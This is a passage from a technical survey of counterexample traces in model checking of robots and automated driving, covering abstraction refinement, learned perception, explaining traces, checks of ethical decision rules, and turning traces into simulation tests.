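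A slightly stricter rule, with a minimum distance of five cells, would have hidden the fault. The person could then enter only after the robot had gone past, so the checker would report that the property holds, even for a robot without brakes. To guard against this, the engineer looks for a witness trace by asking the checker to prove that nobody is ever in cell 6 while the robot is still approaching, $\mathbf{G}\neg(p=1 \wedge x<6)$. If the checker reports that this holds, no run of the model tests the brakes.

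An assumption that removes a counterexample is also a claim about the building, so someone has to check it on site. If the lock on the door fails, the two excluded collisions become possible again.

### Repairing the corridor robot

Suppose that the engineers now install a faster sensor, which reports the person in the same step as they enter. In the model, $s'=p$ becomes $s'=p'$, and the run changes as follows:

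| Step | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,2,0,0) | (0,2,0,0) |
| 1 | (2,2,1,0) | (2,2,1,1) |
| 2 | (4,2,1,1) | (4,1,1,1) |
| 3 | (6,1,1,1) | (5,0,1,1) |

With the new sensor, the robot stops in cell 5 and the property holds. It travels three cells after the person enters, down from five with the old sensor, so a distance of four cells is just enough.

The repair depends on the door's lock. Without it, the robot with the new sensor still hits a person who enters at step 2 or step 3. Anyone who later replaces the door with an open archway needs to run the checker again.

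### Spurious counterexamples and abstraction refinement

The corridor is small enough to check cell by cell. In a larger model, engineers abstract by merging states that seem equivalent, which can produce collisions that the detailed model does not contain. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) lists proneness to "invalid abstractions" among the obstacles practitioners see to using formal methods.

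Let a function $h$ map each detailed state to an abstract state. The abstract model allows a step from $\hat a$ to $\hat b$ if the detailed model allows a step from some state in $\hat a$ to some state in $\hat b$. An abstract trace $\hat s_0, \dots, \hat s_n$ is spurious if the detailed model has no run $s_0, \dots, s_n$ with $h(s_i)=\hat s_i$ at every step.

*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues) gives the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If the modeller merges green and yellow into "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The checker then reports that the light may stay in "go" forever. In the original model, the light can spend two steps in "go" but not a third, so the trace is spurious.

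Their method finds such errors and corrects them automatically. To see it at work on the corridor, take the robot with the new sensor and the locking door, and merge its positions into four zones: far (cells 0 to 3), near (cells 4 and 5), cell 6, and past. The checker now reports a collision:

$$(\text{far},2,0,0),\ (\text{far},2,1,1),\ (\text{near},1,1,1),\ (6,0,1,1)$$

The method then proceeds like this:

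1. **Follow the trace in the detailed model.** Start from the initial states that match the first abstract state. Compute every state that can follow in one step, keep those that match the next abstract state, and continue. In the corridor this gives $(0,2,0,0)$, then $(2,2,1,1)$, then $(4,1,1,1)$.
2. **Find the first step that fails.** From $(4,1,1,1)$ the robot can move only to cell 5, but the trace requires cell 6. If no step had failed, the counterexample would be genuine in the detailed model and the method would report it.
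3. **Refine the abstract state just before the failed step.** Here it contains $(4,1,1,1)$, which the robot reaches, and $(5,1,1,1)$, which it doesn't reach but which can move to cell 6. Merging them created the false step, so the method separates cell 4 from cell 5.
4. **Run the checker on the refined model.** It finds another collision, in which the robot jumps from "far" straight to cell 5. Only cell 3 allows that jump, and the robot is in cell 2. The method separates cell 3 from the rest of "far" and runs the checker a third time, and the property holds.

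Two refinements were enough, and the final model still does not distinguish cells 0, 1 and 2. Leaving such states merged reduces the work of checking a large system. There are usually many ways to split a state, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the one that adds the fewest new states is NP-hard, so they use a quick method that gives a reasonable split. They tried their program on a model of a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 350 variables, which two existing checkers had failed to verify. The program abstracted 144 of the variables and, after three refinements, found a previously unknown bug.

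The opposite approach is to remove behaviour from the model instead of merging states. The longer 2003 paper by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, explains that a violation in such a reduced model is always a violation in the original, although a property reported as true may be false in the original. Someone who needs only failure scenarios, not a proof of safety, can therefore use a reduced model and skip the check for spurious traces.

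Refinement only compares one model with another. If the most detailed model lets a pedestrian cross the road in one step, a trace that relies on this will pass every check, and only a comparison with physical data can reveal the error.

### Learned perception

So far the corridor sensor has followed a simple rule. But many robots use a neural network to detect people, and nobody can write down a rule for when it will miss someone. A modeller can either allow the network to output anything or give it an error rate.

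**Arbitrary outputs.** The variable $s$ may now be 0 or 1 at every step, whether or not anybody is there. Suppose the person enters at step 1, with the robot four cells away, and the network has given no false alarm before that. The outcome depends on the readings at steps 1 and 2:

| Readings at steps 1 and 2 | Robot's cell at steps 3 and 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5, 5 | The robot stops in time |
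| 0, 1 | 6, 7 | It hits the person at speed 1 |
| 0, 0 | 6, 8 | It hits the person at speed 2 |
| 1, 0 | 5, 7 | It drives through the person between two steps |

A single miss at step 1 produces the same four states as the old, slow sensor, so the tester cannot tell from the trace alone whether the sensor was late or the network failed to recognise the person. The tester has to find out which it was, because reproducing the collision means delaying the signal in the first case and making the network miss the person in the second.

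The last row shows a failure that the checker would miss. The robot slows down, loses sight of the person, speeds up again and jumps from cell 5 to cell 7. It is never in cell 6 at the end of a step, so it doesn't violate the property as written. The property needs a second part, $\mathbf{G}\neg(p=1 \wedge x<6<x+v)$, which forbids the robot from passing over an occupied cell. This omission was harmless while the sensor was reliable, but changing one part of a model can easily make another part inadequate.

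If a property holds when the network can output anything, it holds however bad the network is. A robot that relies on the network to avoid people will rarely pass this check, because the allowed outputs include never detecting anyone. The trace is still useful because it shows which missed detections would lead to a failure, and when. The model can't be used to determine whether any real image would cause those misses.

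**Error rates.** Suppose instead that the network misses a person in 5% of readings in tests on recorded images. If the misses are independent, the two traces with a single miss each have a probability of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, and the trace with two misses has a probability of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The total is 0.0975. As in the earlier probabilistic example, the counterexample may have to be a set of traces. If the permitted risk is 0.05, no single trace exceeds it, but the two single-miss traces together do.

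These figures depend on the assumption that the two readings fail independently. Whatever hides a person in one image, such as dark clothing against a dark wall, will probably hide them in the next one too. If the two readings always failed together, the total risk would fall to 0.05. All of it would come from the trace with two misses, which looked least likely under independence, so a tester who trusted the independent rates would have started with the wrong trace.

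The rate also has to come from images that resemble the robot's surroundings. Feng and colleagues assume their rate. In their larger warehouse maps, a magnetic field disturbs the robot's sensors, and they model this as a 0.1 chance of moving into the wrong cell. This makes the calculation easier, but the resulting trace contains only the wrong move, so a tester trying to reproduce it would have to work out what sensor reading could have caused it.

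### Finding the steps that matter

A corridor trace is easy to read because it has only four states with four variables each, but longer traces are harder. Kaleeswaran and colleagues note that traces are often cryptic, that many of their states and variables have nothing to do with the error, and that nothing in them marks the fault that caused it. Of the 116 studies they reviewed, 54 explain counterexamples with graphics, 35 with a trace and 17 with text. They found little work on probabilistic or real-time systems, which include many robots, and few studies that tested explanations on users.

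Some methods look for the critical transition, the step that made the failure certain. Laurent and colleagues' tool searches for it backwards from the end of the trace, trying other continuations at each state until one succeeds. The search was very fast on two versions of a standard deadlock problem, in which the critical transition comes near the end of the trace. It took longer on a program in which the first step made the deadlock unavoidable, because the tool had to explore everything after that step to establish that no correct run existed.

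The steps that led causally to the critical transition often form a much shorter counterexample, which would help a tester. But the shorter version can leave out part of the failure. If two processes block each other and two more do the same, the method identifies only the pair that locked up last. The method's definitions also assume that the system can't return to an earlier state, so a robot that patrols in circles would need a model with a limited number of steps.

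Causal explanation aims to identify what would have had to change for the run to succeed. Debbi distinguishes methods that need only the counterexample from methods that compare it with successful runs. The comparison methods usually find the successful run that differs least from the failed one and treat the differences as candidate causes.

In the corridor with the locking door and the old sensor, the robot avoids a collision only if the person stays out until it has passed:

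$$(0,2,0,0),\ (2,2,0,0),\ (4,2,0,0),\ (6,2,0,0)$$

This run differs from the counterexample in six of the sixteen values, and the earliest difference is the person's entry, which is also the critical transition. Both methods therefore identify the person's entry as the cause, which doesn't help an engineer fix the robot. This result is almost unavoidable because the person's entry is the only choice in the model, while the slow sensor is part of its fixed rules.

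Comparing the counterexample with the repaired robot's run is more informative. The two runs differ in only four values, and the earliest difference is the sensor reading at step 1. But the engineer had to suspect the sensor and change its rule before making this comparison. The engineer could search more widely by turning each doubtful rule into a choice, such as a slow or fast sensor, and checking which choices lead to success.

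Explanations in ordinary language would help people who cannot read a trace. Feng and colleagues use sentences that all follow the template "The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨proposition⟩". They also tested their method on five warehouse maps with between 100 and 2,500 cells, where the robot's probability of entering the human zone could be at most 0.1. Three sentences were enough for every map, and the calculation took at most about 32 seconds. An older method, which minimises the number of states instead, reached the one-hour time limit on the three largest maps.

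A counterexample described in fewer sentences can still contain more states. On the map with 400 cells, the three sentences covered 39 states, while the older method found a counterexample with 19. The sentences are also less precise than the states. "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" is true of at least one state in the counterexample, but the robot may do something else in other places north of the pick-up area.

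The template also cannot represent chance, which is a more serious problem for a tester. In the small warehouse with nine cells, the explanation is that the robot moves south when north of the pick-up area, east when west of it, north when in it, and stops when in the human zone. None of these actions takes the robot into the human zone, which lies east of the pick-up area. The robot gets there by drifting east while trying to go north, and the explanation omits this drift.

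## Reading a trace as a functional or an ethical failure

A trace that has passed these checks is still only a list of states. Before anyone can fix or test the system, someone has to say in words what went wrong, who was harmed, and what the system could have done instead. For the corridor robot with the old sensor and the locking door, the description might be: "A person stepped into the robot's path when the robot was four cells away. The robot hit them two steps later, at speed 1. It would have stopped in time if it had begun to slow down one step earlier."

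The first two sentences come straight from the states. The third describes a run that did not happen, so it needs a separate check. The engineer can replace the braking rule with a free choice from a given step onwards and use the checker to find out whether any run then avoids the collision. A run avoids it when the choice is free from step 1, but none does when the choice is free only from step 2. At step 1 the old sensor had not yet reported anybody, so the fault again lies with the sensor, not the braking rule.

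In a functional failure, the system does not do its job or breaks a safety limit while doing it. In an ethical failure, somebody ends up worse off than the values behind the system allow, often because the system had to choose between them and something else. One collision can be both. The difference lies mostly in the requirement that was violated. A functional requirement usually rules out a state, such as two vehicles in the same place, while an ethical requirement usually involves comparing options, as in "nobody falls into the hole if the robot could have prevented it". The reader of the trace therefore has to know what other options the system had to recognize an ethical failure.

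### A motorway planner and a hidden stop

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked the behaviour planner of Highway Pilot, an automated driving system for motorways that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing together. The planner decides when to accelerate, brake or change lane. Its C++ code changed constantly, so they built a tool that automatically translates the code into a model and passes it to nuXmv, a symbolic model checker. They applied the tool to more than 1,000 lines that decide on lane changes towards the fast lane. The real code is confidential, but they published a mock planner of about 100 lines that reproduces both faults described below.

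The environment model is a straight motorway with three lanes and an adjustable number of other cars. At each one-second step, every other car may pick any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 metres per second squared, and may also start a lane change or abandon one halfway. The other cars' behaviour is limited so that the ego vehicle can always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 metres per second squared. König and colleagues used the checker to prove that no other car can force the ego vehicle into a collision. They therefore knew before reading a trace that the planner could have avoided any collision in it. The property they checked, "no blamable crash", forbids the ego vehicle from overlapping with any car in front.

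The first counterexample has seven states. A car directly ahead of the ego vehicle is leaving the lane, and a second car, farther ahead, is braking hard. The planner tracks only the nearest car in front and behind, in its own lane and in each neighbouring lane. The nearest car in front is speeding up and pulling away, so the planner treats the road as clear and accelerates from 9 to 11 metres per second. The ego vehicle hits the second car, which has stopped. Because the model assumes perfect sensors, the failure comes from the planner's data structure, which has no place for a second car ahead in the same lane.

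Tracking two cars would not fix this. König and colleagues point out that if the planner tracks any fixed number of cars, the same thing can happen with one more car, if the farthest one stands still and the others leave the lane one by one. The planner has to keep enough distance to stop even then.

In the second counterexample, the ego vehicle decides to move into the middle lane, indicates for two steps, and then moves. Meanwhile a car from the far lane moves into the same place. The planner looks only one lane across, so the middle lane seems free throughout. König and colleagues consider the ego vehicle "at least partially to blame", though the other driver could also have given way. A local repair is enough here, as the planner could either cancel a lane change more readily or track cars that are between the two lanes beyond its own. With both faults fixed, the checker proved that the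 mock planner satisfies the property.

The wrong decision comes one step before the collision in the first trace and four steps before it in the second trace. A tester who reproduced only the last second of that trace would see two cars steering into each other and would probably blame the steering.

The tool draws each trace as a series of overhead pictures of the road, so developers did not have to read lists of variables. König and colleagues found that developers quickly understood a fault from these pictures. Bounded checks took about 20 minutes with ten other cars, but about two minutes or less with up to four, which is fast enough to run on every proposed code change. Checks with more than two other cars never revealed anything new. Annoyingly, the checker kept returning essentially the same counterexample until somebody fixed the fault. König and colleagues got both traces from one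 version of the planner only because they forbade the ego vehicle to change lanes in one run. They concede that ordinary testing would have found both faults, though with considerably more effort.

### A recovery that never starts

Sometimes the checker returns a number, and the engineer has to find the failure that explains it. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia et al., 2025) presents a tool that translates a robot's software into a model for statistical model checking. This method generates random runs of the model until it can estimate, within a chosen margin of error, how often a property holds. The paper's example is an assembly robot that moves a block with a gripper. The robot chooses its next skill using a behaviour tree, a branching plan that it works through repeatedly.

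The requirement is that the robot moves the block successfully or, if it has to abort the move, starts its recovery routine before a time limit:

$$\big(\text{abort} \rightarrow t < t_{\text{abort}} + t_{\text{timeout}}\big)\ \mathbf{U}\ (\text{success} \vee \text{recovery})$$

The checker estimated the probability of this at 0.499, with a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. In the model, the block falls from the gripper half the time, so the robot must be failing almost every time this happens, not just when the block falls at an awkward moment.

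To find the cause, Henkel and colleagues exported the random runs as a table and inspected them. The behaviour tree checked for a fallen block only before starting the move, so the robot could not detect a fall during the move and never started the recovery. They replaced one node of the tree with a version that keeps repeating the earlier check, and the estimated probability rose to 1.

In this failure, the robot drops the block during a move and never picks it up again. Its software has a routine for doing so, but one node keeps the robot from reaching that routine. Nobody gets hurt, but the job does not get done. A real gripper presumably drops far fewer than half its blocks, so the 0.499 is not a forecast. An estimate of 1 from random runs is weaker than a proof, because this kind of checking can miss rare failures.

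### The robot, the hole and the two people

The robot on the grid of 25 squares comes from an earlier experiment with physical robots. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a robot a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action before the robot acts and predicts what would happen to the robot and to the people nearby. One way to score the predictions is to give each party 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If all the actions leave people equally safe, the engine allows whichever are safe for the robot. Otherwise it allows only those with the least bad outcome for people. The robot normally avoids collisions, but under this rule it should block somebody who is walking towards a hole, even if they collide, because a collision has a better score than a fall.

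Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a program that Agent JPF could check. Their version adds up the scores for the people, keeps only the actions with the lowest total, and uses the robot's own score only to choose among those. The hole is in the central square. The robot and the two people start in a column along one side, and the robot cannot reach its goal in a single move. At each step the robot can travel in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine predicts a fall for anybody standing next to the hole.

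The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but could not prove that nobody falls into the hole. In one trace, the second person is next to the hole and will fall in at the next step, while the robot is on the opposite side with the hole in its way.

At that moment every action ended with the person in the hole, so the engine cannot be at fault for choosing among equally bad options. The same does not seem true of the earlier moves. On its first move the robot always went to the far corner, because that was the closest square to its goal that it could safely reach. Dennis and colleagues say the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random from all the squares it could safely reach that were equally far from the hole.

 

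From another of those squares, the robot might have had a clear path to the second person. But when the robot moved, the engine could not yet predict a fall, because each person had to take at least one step first. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot avoid a move that leaves it only bad options later, a limitation that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. It is fair to say that the second person fell because the robot had gone to the far corner before anybody was in danger, and the hole then blocked its way back.

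Since the full property was false, they proved a weaker one for each person. In words, if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never later believes that they have fallen in:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{danger} \wedge \text{path}) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\neg\text{fallen}\big)$$

The published formula has the form $\mathbf{G}(\text{danger} \wedge \text{path}) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\neg\text{fallen}$. By the usual conventions, it constrains only runs in which the person is in danger at every step from the start. Nobody starts next to the hole, so there are no such runs, and the formula is true however the robot behaves. The accompanying explanation begins "it is always the case that if", which suggests a stronger formula in which the first $\mathbf{G}$ applies to the whole implication. Anyone repeating the check should use that version.

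Surprisingly, the property holds for both people, even when they step up to the hole at once and the robot has to choose between them. In every such case the hole is between the robot and the second person, so there is no safe path to that person and the property does not apply. The proof therefore depends on the robot's tendency to go to the far corner, and is little evidence of how the engine would handle a real dilemma, where the robot could reach either person but not both.

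The robot's habitual first move also puts all the risk on one person. Dennis and colleagues exported the model to the probabilistic checker PRISM and found that the first person never falls in, while the second falls in with probability 0.71875 (23/32). The two people behave identically, and the scores do not distinguish between them. None of the properties concerned fairness between the two, so only someone who asked which person was at risk would notice the difference.

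They also checked the engine without the grid. A test environment offered it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gives 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine allowed an action that put a person in the hole only if every other action would have done so too. It allowed an action that put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would have either done the same or harmed a person.

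Even bumping into somebody counts as harm to a person, so this robot would drive into the hole to avoid a collision. The engine is following its rule correctly, but many people would want a different rule. Dennis and colleagues recognise that their language cannot treat a very bad outcome for the robot as worse than a slight one for a person.

### The same experiment on physical robots

In the original experiment, the robot and the "people" were all e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. With one person to protect, the robot succeeded every time. With two, the results were very different from those of the model:

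| Outcome with two people | Physical robots | Model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one escapes the hole | about 58% of runs | 100% |
| Both escape | 9% | about 28% |
| Neither escapes | about 42% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's much cruder environment, in which the robot can reach any square in one step. A physical robot needs time to move, and it often did not have enough to reach both people. The people in the model also move or wait at random, whereas the e-pucks standing in for them headed steadily for the hole. Small variations in when the e-pucks set off and in which direction determined which was in danger first.

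Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes a physical run in which the robot keeps switching between the two in danger and saves neither. The model cannot produce this failure because its robot reaches any location in one step, so it loses no time by switching. The worst outcome in the laboratory, which happened in about two runs out of five, therefore has probability zero in the model.

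The two programs also differed. The physical robot added up weighted scores for every factor, including progress towards its goal, whereas the checked version put people strictly first. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* concludes from this mismatch that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical decision-making from Python code that is mixed in with the rest of a robot's program. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote the decision-making as a separate module, in a restricted style so that a translator could turn it into a model for Agent JPF.

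The module by Bremner and colleagues follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which they chose as a familiar test case and not as a serious code of ethics. The robot must first keep people from harm, then obey orders, then protect itself. The checked properties compare the module's selected task with the alternatives. For example, the module may select a task that takes the robot farther from its ordered destination only if the alternative would bring a person closer to danger. With two tasks to choose from, the properties for all three laws held, and each check covered 1,192 states in under a minute. With three tasks, they stopped the checker after a week.

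One more property, that the module eventually selects some task, failed quickly. The counterexample arose because the test environment could return any comparison, including that task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. Real distances cannot be related in this way, but a hasty reader might have taken the counterexample for another case of dithering. With circular comparisons ruled out, this property and the other three also held for three tasks. The checks for the three laws covered 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 77 hours each.

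They also ran the whole system on two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, with one standing in for the person. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained a safe object and a "dangerous" one. In five set-ups the ethical robot did the following:

- It went to the safe object although its own goal was the dangerous one.
- When the person ordered it to the dangerous object, it went there.
- When the person headed for the dangerous object, it stepped in and stopped them, although this brought it close to danger itself.
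- It did the same when it was under orders to go elsewhere, and carried out the order afterwards.
- With an extra rule that favoured arriving early, it met the person directly on their path instead of approaching from the side.

The robot's predictions of walking times were inaccurate, but it made a new plan about once a second and still intercepted the person. Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each set-up, so there is no failure rate to compare with the e-pucks' 42%. They accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and claim only that a checker can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

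### Broken rules and bad rules

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) points out that even if everyone agreed about values, programmers could implement the rules wrongly, or the rules could fail to express those values. An engineer with a trace can usually tell which happened by finding the step where the system made its choice and working out by hand what the rules recommend there. If the system did something else, the program is wrong. If the system followed the rules and people still object, either the rules or the facts someone supplied to them are wrong. If every option at that step was bad, the engineer has to repeat the check at an earlier step.

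Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a kind of formal property for each mistake. One kind states that the program always picks the least bad option according to its rules, as in the checks on the consequence engine and on Asimov's laws. The other kind states that, in a specific scenario where people know what they want the system to do, the system does it.

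An uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing is an example of the second kind. Its principles, from most to least serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property. It may have up to four places to land:

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Damage to property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to property |
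| Field with people in it | Harm to people |

The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. A counterexample would have meant that the principles, or their order, did not produce the behaviour the designers wanted.

The table ranks the road and the field with power lines equally because both violate the same single principle. However, the description of the field mentions a risk to objects on the ground, "possibly other aircraft", and another aircraft could have people in it. In that case the field would belong in a worse category, but model checking cannot reveal this unless somebody first adds the people to the model.

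### The house that would not evacuate

The rules gave the intended answer in the aircraft example, but Dennis and Fisher also report a case where the rules did not. A smart home controls the lights and can tell people to leave. The designers wanted it to turn on the lights and evacuate everybody when there was a fire at night, but it did not do so.

The house applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. In this version an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

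1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one of its intended consequences is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones overall.

The designers gave the safety of the people a value of 10. They gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The house could do either, both or neither of two things:

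| Action | Result at night | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody leaves | 0 |
| Lights only | Nobody leaves, and the lights use electricity | −1 |
| Evacuation call only | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | 0 |
| Lights and evacuation call | Everybody gets out | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Only the last action does any good, and it breaks the fourth condition. The program treats one thing as the means to another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, people could not have seen, so they would not have left and would not be safe. The lights being on, which counts as slightly bad, is therefore the means to their safety, which is good. The condition ignores the size of the values, so it would rule out the action even if the lights were a millionth as bad.

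The program followed its rule exactly, and a property of the first kind, that the house never takes an impermissible action, would have held. The property that failed was about the scenario, and required the house to evacuate if there is a fire, whatever the time of day. By day people can see without the lights, so the fourth condition does not prevent evacuation, and someone who tested the house only in daylight could have missed the problem.

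The program's designers could not agree on what to change. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to the use of electricity, as a side effect of the lights being on. Using electricity does not help anybody see, so the negative consequence would no longer be a means to anything, and the fourth condition would be met. The simplified example they print also fails the second and third conditions. It fails the second because it lists the lights being on, with a value of −1, as an intended consequence. Moving the −1 fixes this too. The example fails the third because the only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, has no value of its own. Meeting the third condition would also require listing people's safety as an intended consequence.

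That rather strengthens their argument, because the model's consequences are easy to overlook even though it has only two actions, a few causal rules and two values.

### When people disagree about what is right

A serious objection to this approach is that a checker needs a requirement, and people disagree about ethics. In the well-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. People disagree about what to do, and small changes in how the story is told can change their answers substantially. If nobody can define the correct output, a counterexample shows only that the system's behavior conflicts with the views of whoever wrote the property.

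Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that a system still needs checking after the people affected have stated their values and priorities and approved the result, because their approval doesn't make it correct by definition. Each line of the smart home's description looks reasonable, and most people would probably have approved it without realising that the system would leave people in a burning house.

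They themselves reply that people can disagree about some cases and still agree about others. Hardly anybody thinks that a house should save electricity during a fire, or that an aircraft should land on people when there is an empty field. Engineers can write such scenarios down and check them whatever the underlying theory. The researchers also suggest that a system which learns its users' preferences could recheck itself against a standard set of scenarios and warn somebody if the preferences conflict with that set.

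This works for the cases that people agree on, which are also the ones where a failure would be hardest to excuse. It does not settle disputed cases such as the trolley problem, but a trace still gives the people who disagree something definite to discuss. People would probably agree quickly that a robot should put people first, but they might hesitate over whether it should drive into a hole to avoid brushing against somebody.

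*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes that developers write ethical properties down explicitly and use them both throughout an AI system's development and when the system selects an action. Each property has a priority. To compare two actions, the paper's program counts violations at the highest priority first and moves to the next priority only if the counts are equal. In the paper's example, protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program ranks lying to an attacker above revealing where the victim is. It needs no special exception for lies that save lives, and it still records the lie as a violation. Organisations with different values can change the priorities without changing the program, but any guarantee then holds only relative to the priorities they chose.

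If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports a tie and leaves the decision to a person or a further rule. The aircraft's choice between the road and the power lines would be such a tie. A tie gives someone reading traces a useful third verdict, that the rules do not cover the case, in addition to "the program broke the rule" and "the rule is bad".

Their example also has consequences that a scenario check would expose. Each property is either violated or not, so endangering one person ranks the same as endangering ten. (The consequence engine, which adds up scores, would distinguish them.) Non-discrimination is a strict rule, so the program rejects any action that violates it if an alternative does not. It would therefore choose a fair action that results in a death over a discriminatory one that saves a life. Some people might defend that choice, but they should at least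 know that their rules lead to it.

Drechsler and Plump describe two other recent approaches that use deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Priya and Rao combine it with temporal operators, so a requirement can state what a system ought to do over time. They used automated theorem proving to check the fairness and explainability of systems that predict reoffending and loan repayment. Ghosh and Smith label each action in a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then apply a model checker. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft. The wider field is beginning to treat such requirements as ordinary engineering. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists adherence to ethical norms among the qualities that engineers should consider in addition to safety and security.

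All these methods depend on somebody labelling situations with terms such as "endangers life" or "manipulates a person". Drechsler and Plump warn that if the label is wrong, a formally correct decision may still be wrong. Testers face the same difficulty when they decide from a recording whether the failure in the trace has happened again. Almost anyone can see whether a robot is in a hole, but to recognise manipulation in a recorded conversation, a tester would first need a definition that two observers apply in the same way.

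## Turning an abstract trace into an executable test

The corridor trace has no metres or seconds in it. Turning it into a test takes six steps, shown here for the robot with the old sensor and the locking door:

1. **Separate what the tester controls from what the system decides.** The tester controls the person, $p$. The robot's position, speed and sensor reading, $x$, $v$ and $s$, are its own business.
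2. **Map each abstract value to a range.** If a cell is 0.5 m long, "robot in cell 2, person in cell 6" can mean any gap from 1.5 to 2.5 m.
3. **Choose values within the ranges.** Here the tester picks a gap of 2.0 m.
4. **Fix the initial conditions.** The model starts with the robot already at full speed, but a real robot starts from a standstill. To reach 2 m/s at an acceleration of 1 m/s² it needs a run-up of 2 m. It also needs a destination beyond cell 6.
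5. **Define the triggers.** The person steps out when the robot is 2.0 m away.
6. **Write the result in a scenario language** that the simulator can execute.

If the trace is still in the checker's vocabulary, it first has to be translated back into the original model's terms, as Simmons and colleagues did for Livingstone. Gerking, Schäfer and colleagues do this in *Domain-Specific Model Checking for Cyber-Physical Systems* for a protocol that one car uses to warn another that it is overtaking, although turning the design into input for the model checker UPPAAL takes 13 stages.

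### Leaving out the system's own steps

If the tester scripted the robot's moves as well as the person's, the robot would hit the person whatever its software did, so the run would test only the script. Too much interference can also prevent failures. *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation* (Graebener, 2024), a thesis on generating tests for autonomous systems, argues that a test that keeps a faulty system from making wrong decisions is useless, because the purpose is to see what the system chooses.

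*Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) uses the model checker nuXmv to check the claim that two other cars on a motorway can never move from one arrangement around the ego vehicle to another. The counterexample is a trace in which they do, and it becomes a script for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The script keeps only the starting position and destination from the ego vehicle's part of the trace, and AI-based driving software controls the car between those two points.

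Deleting the system's steps can leave holes, because the other actors may have been responding to them. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, fill these holes with waits. Their robot is a humanoid torso that hands an object to a person. It should let go only if its sensors detect that the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. The team takes a witness trace from UPPAAL, drops the robot's actions and concretises the person's:

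| Abstract step | Concrete step |
|---|---|
| Activate the robot | Speak the first command for 5 seconds |
| Pause | Wait 2 seconds |
| Receive the robot's signal that the handover is starting | Wait for the signal, for at most 60 seconds |
| Signal readiness | Speak the second command for 2 seconds |
| Look at the object | Move the head to a random pose within set ranges, such as an angle of 15 to 40 degrees |

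All that remains of the robot here is a signal that the person waits for, with a time limit in case it never comes.

Tests built this way reached situations that random ones missed. In 100 tests with random human actions, and another 100 that also made sure to activate the robot, the person never met all three conditions, so the robot never had to release the object. Two of the four tests built from traces reached that point. In one of the four, the robot's hand also hit the person while moving faster than the safety limit of 250 mm/s, which had not happened in any of the other 200 tests. The traces came from requirements about releasing the object and deciding in time, so the checker had not predicted the collision. It appeared once the simulator supplied real arm movements, and the team noticed it because they monitored every requirement, not only the ones used to generate the traces.

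One abstract sequence can yield many tests. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), another handover study, uses the sequence as a template and fills it in pseudorandomly. Webster and colleagues also vary the robot's initial pose and the force the person applies.

The boundary between the system and the tester depends on what is being tested. In a test of the whole corridor robot, the robot produces the sensor reading $s$, but in a test of the braking software alone, the tester supplies $s$ and can reproduce a late or missed detection exactly. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) makes this boundary explicit in its scenario language, SCSL. Each scenario can list variables that the test equipment may change to make the scenario's formulas true. If the list is empty, the equipment only observes, and a false formula fails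 the test.

### The corridor robot in metres and seconds

If a cell is 0.5 m long and a step lasts 0.5 s, a speed of two cells per step is 2 m/s, and slowing by one cell per step at each step is a deceleration of 2 m/s². The person enters when the robot is four cells, or 2.0 m, away.

Suppose a physical robot takes $d$ seconds from the person's entry to the start of braking. It covers $2d$ metres in that time and then needs $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1.0$ m to stop, so its stopping distance is

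$$2d + 1.0 \text{ m}$$

It reaches the person at speed only if this is more than 2.0 m, which means that $d$ has to be above 0.5 s.

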